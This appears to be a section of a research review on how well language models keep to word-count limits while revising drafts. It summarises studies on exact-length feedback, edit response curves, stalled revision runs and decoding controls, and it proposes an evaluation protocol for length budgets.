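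Versions 3 to 5 received 61% of the votes, and Adams and colleagues emphasise this figure in suggesting that readers like summaries somewhat denser than GPT-4's usual ones. But those three versions averaged only about 20% each, compared with 31% for version 2. The readers also agreed only slightly more than chance, with a kappa of 0.112, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Some readers probably prefer denser summaries, but in one example, an added fact about a television network didn't make up for an awkward sentence that GPT-4 had compressed to make room for it.

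## Can a model stay within a length limit while it revises?

The strongest recent models reach an exact word count almost every time if a program counts the words and they have several attempts. Many weaker models can't, and models often break a limit when no program counts the words. A length budget can rule out length as the reason later drafts score higher only if those drafts stay within it. Judges may also penalise drafts that exceed the budget, as probably happened when Autoreason's rankings reversed under word limits.

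### Exact targets and upper limits

*LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 26 models stay within an upper length limit and how well they hit an exact word count, using lengths from 16 to 8,192 words. On a scale from 0 to 100, 19 models scored above 90 for upper limits, but 23 scored below 60 for exact targets.

The high scores for upper limits are weak evidence that models can keep to tight ones, because four of the ten limits were 1,024 words or more, and a model that usually writes 400 words would meet those without being given a limit. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) set tighter limits for 802 AlpacaEval questions. Each limit was the length of the shortest ordinary answer from three strong models, and the prompt stated it once. GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit in 49% of cases, compared with 77% when the prompt didn't state one. Llama 3 8B, a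 much weaker model, exceeded it in only 7%. All these models are old, but the results show that a more capable model isn't necessarily better at keeping to a length limit.

An upper limit also doesn't make drafts equal in length. A 300-word first draft and a 500-word revision both meet a 500-word limit, although the text has grown by two thirds.

### Eight revisions with an exact count

A revision may fail because the feedback is poor or because the model doesn't act on good feedback. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, isolated the second cause by having a program write the feedback. Each of their 480 exact-length cases had a writing task, a target length between 10 and 500 words, and three to five required words or phrases. After each failed draft, the program reported the current word count, the target, how many words to add or remove, and which required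 words or phrases were missing. The model could revise up to eight times, and a run ended as soon as a draft met every condition.

The table shows the percentage of cases that eight of the 19 models had solved by each revision.

| Model | First draft | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 | 32.4 | 63.0 | 96.0 | 99.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 | 42.4 | 71.8 | 90.6 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7 | 25.1 | 48.0 | 77.0 | 96.2 |
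| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3 | 13.4 | 34.9 | 69.3 | 88.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 12.5 | 25.8 | 56.5 | 79.4 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9 | 8.4 | 13.4 | 26.3 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8 | 3.1 | 6.0 | 16.9 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

No model got the length right in more than 7.3% of its first drafts, so nearly all the successes came from revision. Even the best two models still failed more than half the time after one revision. A loop that allows only one revision would therefore reject many drafts that the models could have fixed with more.

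Neither size nor age explains the ranking. Llama 3.1 8B did better than Qwen3 32B and the much newer Qwen3.7 Plus. It kept its advantage over similar models when Jiang and colleagues gave different models the same draft to revise, so the advantage didn't come from better first drafts. In 240 cases, Llama 3.1 8B reached the target from 85% of Qwen3 14B's drafts, while Qwen3 14B did so from 16% of its own.

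This test is stricter than most length budgets, which don't require an exact match, so a model could fail it and still be useful under an upper limit. But it is easier than ordinary self-refinement because the models only had to fix the length and keep the required phrases, not improve the content as well. The runs also stopped at the first success, so they don't show whether a model that reaches 500 words would stay there in later rounds.

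Jiang and colleagues checked for lost content, though they didn't measure the quality of the writing. When they also required a text to keep every entity from the draft, such as a person or a place, Llama 3.1 70B's success rate fell from 88% to 85%, and Qwen3.7 Plus's fell from 43% to 31%. So more than a quarter of Qwen3.7 Plus's successful texts had lost at least one entity. A revision made under a length budget can therefore look worse because the model cut content it should have kept.

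### Errors and edits

Let $W(t)$ be the number of words after revision $t$ and $N$ the target. Jiang and colleagues define the signed error and the edit as

$$d(t) = W(t) - N, \qquad a(t) = W(t+1) - W(t)$$

The error $d(t)$ is positive when the text is too long, and the edit $a(t)$ is negative when the model shortens it. The next error is $d(t+1) = d(t) + a(t)$, so a perfect correction has $a(t) = -d(t)$.

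Under-correction means that an edit moves the length toward the target but not far enough. For example, a hypothetical reviser with a target of 500 words might always make 40% of the requested change, rounded to whole words.

| Revision | Words | Error | Next edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 560 | +60 | −24 |
| 1 | 536 | +36 | −14 |
| 2 | 522 | +22 | −9 |
| 3 | 513 | +13 | −5 |
| 4 | 508 | +8 | −3 |
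| 8 | 501 | +1 | – |

After eight revisions, the reviser has removed 59 of the 60 surplus words. The draft is still one word too long, so it fails whether 500 words is an exact target or an upper limit. With a 5% tolerance, it would have passed at the second revision.

Cutting too many words does less harm when the target is an upper limit than when it is an exact length. A reviser that removes 80 words instead of 60 misses the exact target but is immediately under the limit. Qwen3 32B sometimes removed more words than the program requested, so its 30% success rate on exact targets may understate how well it would keep to an upper limit.

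### Response curves and reluctance to delete

In a full run, each model's errors depend on its earlier edits, which makes models hard to compare. Jiang and colleagues therefore gave ten models the same drafts and changed only the target, asking for 1 to 50 words more or fewer. A response curve shows the median change a model made for each change requested. If a model corrected perfectly, the requested and actual changes would be equal. The curves from 24 texts had much the same shape as those from another 48, so they reflect stable tendencies of the models and not just the choice of texts.

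Two of the ten models, Llama 3.1 8B Base and Qwen3 8B Base, were base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been post-trained to follow instructions. Over a range of requests to remove words, the median change in length was close to zero for both.

The post-trained versions behaved differently from the base models and from each other. The table gives the percentage of edits of each kind on the 48 texts, with requests to add and to delete combined. The columns overlap because an edit in the right direction can overshoot so far that the error grows.

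| Model | Right direction | Length unchanged | Error grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Base | 30.7 | 46.2 | 51.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 90.1 | 5.8 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3 8B Base | 39.1 | 35.9 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3 8B Instruct | 47.4 | 49.8 | 14.2 |

Llama's post-trained version nearly always changed the length in the right direction, and the tendency to avoid deleting text mostly disappeared. Qwen's post-trained version increased the length error much less often, but largely because half of its edits left the length unchanged. Larger Qwen3 models weren't consistently better. Qwen3 30B-A3B's median length change was zero for every requested change from 10 words fewer to 20 words more.

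A model that prefers adding to deleting, as described earlier, may still delete when told to. When Santagata and De Nobili had a Llama 3.1 model turn text into palindromes, it added letters instead of removing them about 98% of the time. But Llama 3.1 8B Instruct usually deletes words when told how many to remove.

The curves are less useful for predicting a particular run. In ordinary multi-round runs, using each model's own curve instead of one shared curve reduced the average error in predicting its edits from 17.5 words to 15.5. But for six of the nine models in this comparison, predicting no change was more accurate than using the model's own curve.

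### Failed runs that repeat earlier drafts

Most of the 5,272 runs that failed to reach an exact length got stuck. Of these failed runs, 85% contained an exact copy of an earlier draft, and 55% ended with three identical drafts in a row. The abstracts that GPT-5.5 polished in Wu and colleagues' study also stopped changing, but they had no outstanding error. In the failed runs, the model kept returning the same text even though the program repeatedly specified how many words to add or remove.

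Runs with more repetition by the fourth revision were much less likely to succeed later, even after Jiang and colleagues adjusted for the remaining error. To test whether the earlier conversation was keeping models stuck, they removed it from the prompt, leaving only the task, the current draft and the program's report. This increased how often the next draft was new by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 for GLM-4 9B. The final success rate rose much less, from 10.8% to 21.7% for Llama and from 3.3% to 8.3% for GLM, and the Llama gain could be due to chance (p = 0.064).

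Extra rounds rarely helped either. When Jiang and colleagues continued 144 failed runs for up to 32 revisions, 12 succeeded, ten of them with Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers with a length budget can therefore stop trying to repair a draft after about eight revisions, or sooner if the model returns the draft unchanged.

### Weaker controls

Most refinement loops don't give the model an exact word count. The weakest approach states the limit only in the first prompt, as in Javaji and colleagues' idea task, where later prompts left out the limit of 100 to 200 words. Some of Autoreason's memos ran over even though the limit remained in the prompt.

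A model that is reminded of a length limit still has to estimate how long its text is. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, asked three small open models to estimate the length of their own summaries, and the errors grew with the length of the text. The researchers then had a program insert a running word count after each sentence as the model wrote. With the count, Qwen3-8B's summaries came within 10 words of the target 48% of the time, compared with 6% without it, and a judge's quality ratings barely changed. On open-ended questions, though, the models sometimes gave worse answers in order to fill the requested length.

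Example answers control length less reliably. With one example in the prompt and no running count, Qwen3-8B missed its target by an average of 141 words on summaries, compared with 61 without the example. On biographies, the example reduced the average miss from 55 words to 39.

In *Show and Tell*, Bohr (2025) compared the effects of instructions and examples in 160 two-turn coding sessions with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The system prompt was empty, asked for the minimum code that works, showed two short functions, or combined the instruction with the examples. The second turn asked all four groups for the same revision, to improve readability, maintainability and error handling. Bohr calls the ability to limit growth at this stage "expansion discipline" and concludes that instructions provide it while examples don't.

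| System prompt | First draft (tokens) | Tokens added | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 2,560 | 266 | 1.10 |
| Examples | 2,036 | 268 | 1.13 |
| Instructions | 1,113 | 175 | 1.16 |
| Both | 759 | 126 | 1.17 |

The conclusion holds only for the number of tokens added. The growth factors, calculated here from Bohr's averages, show the opposite, since the shortest programs grew by the largest percentage. Part of the growth is also legitimate because the revision request asked for error handling. The instructions clearly kept the final programs shorter (885 tokens with both controls, 2,826 with neither), but mainly by shortening the first draft. *Beyond Passing Tests* reports a similar pattern for longer coding projects.

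Another option is to control when the model stops writing. *Say Less, Mean Better* (Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, MinimalLM, that does this without training. It prompts the model for a complete answer of about 200 words. If the answer runs long, the system raises the probability of the token that ends it, but only at the end of a sentence or another closed unit. On 330 questions, MinimalLM cut the output of three small open models by 47.6%. The length instruction alone cut it by 45.3%, so controlling when the model stops added only 2.3 percentage points.

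The shorter answers lost some content. The judge's average rating fell from 8.42 to 8.04 out of 10, and it found requested information missing in 22.9% of answers, up from 12.6%, although it tended to over-report such gaps. Simply cutting the ordinary answers to the same length gave a much lower rating of 6.46.

MinimalLM hasn't been tested in a refinement loop, and it might work poorly there because ending a text early can't remove a redundant paragraph from the middle. The word limit can also act as a target. In mathematics, Mistral-7B's ordinary answer had only 183 tokens, and MinimalLM lengthened it to 260. A reviser with a 500-word limit might likewise lengthen a good 300-word draft to reach the limit.

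Training can also make models better at following limits. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* trained Llama 2 70B on pairs in which an answer over the stated limit was always ranked lower, and the violation rate fell to 7%, compared with 66% after ordinary preference training. Researchers could use such a model in a self-refinement loop with its weights fixed, but they would learn little about how other models revise.

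No study seems to have compared stating the limit once, repeating it each round, and repeating it with a word count in the same refinement loop. The evidence that providing a word count works best therefore comes from different tasks and models. It is still fairly convincing, because Xiao and colleagues directly compared writing with and without a count, and because models are bad at estimating word counts themselves.

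### A protocol for a length budget

The following procedure would make a length budget a fairer test of self-refinement. It combines parts of the studies above, and no one has tested it as a whole.

1. Set a narrow range before the experiment, such as 450 to 500 words, and apply it to the first draft as well. The lower bound stops a short first draft from growing within the limit. The range should be close to the length the model would normally choose, because a much tighter one changes the task.
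2. Count the words with a program and publish the counting rule. Jiang and colleagues' rule treats "don't" as one word, while the function in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* splits it into two, so a text can pass one count and fail the other.
3. Repeat the range in every revision prompt, together with the current count and the number of words to add or remove.
4. After each revision of the content, allow up to eight further attempts to correct only the length. These repairs don't count as rounds, but the first draft should have the same number available.
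5. Reject any draft that is still outside the range and keep the last valid one, instead of cutting the text to fit.
6. Give the final judge the task without the limit, so that it can't reward or penalise a text for its word count.
7. Report how many drafts missed the range in each round, by how much, and how many repairs the others needed.

How an evaluation treats rejected drafts can change its result considerably. Suppose a loop revises 100 essays and 20 of the revisions never fit the length range. Among the other 80, a judge prefers the revision in 48 cases and the first draft in 32.

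| Treatment of the 20 rejected revisions | Win rate of the revisions |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 48 of 80, or 60% |
| Keep the first draft and count a tie as half a win | 58 of 100, or 58% |
| Count them as losses | 48 of 100, or 48% |

Leaving out essays whose revisions miss the length range probably makes the loop look better than it is, because the remaining essays were easier to fit into the range. Counting them as losses, as *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* does with overlong answers, combines writing quality and length control in one score. Keeping the first draft best reflects what a user of the loop would receive, so it is a sensible main result to report, along with the number of rejections. Without that number, a small gain could mean either that the revisions were no better or that most of them were rejected before judging.
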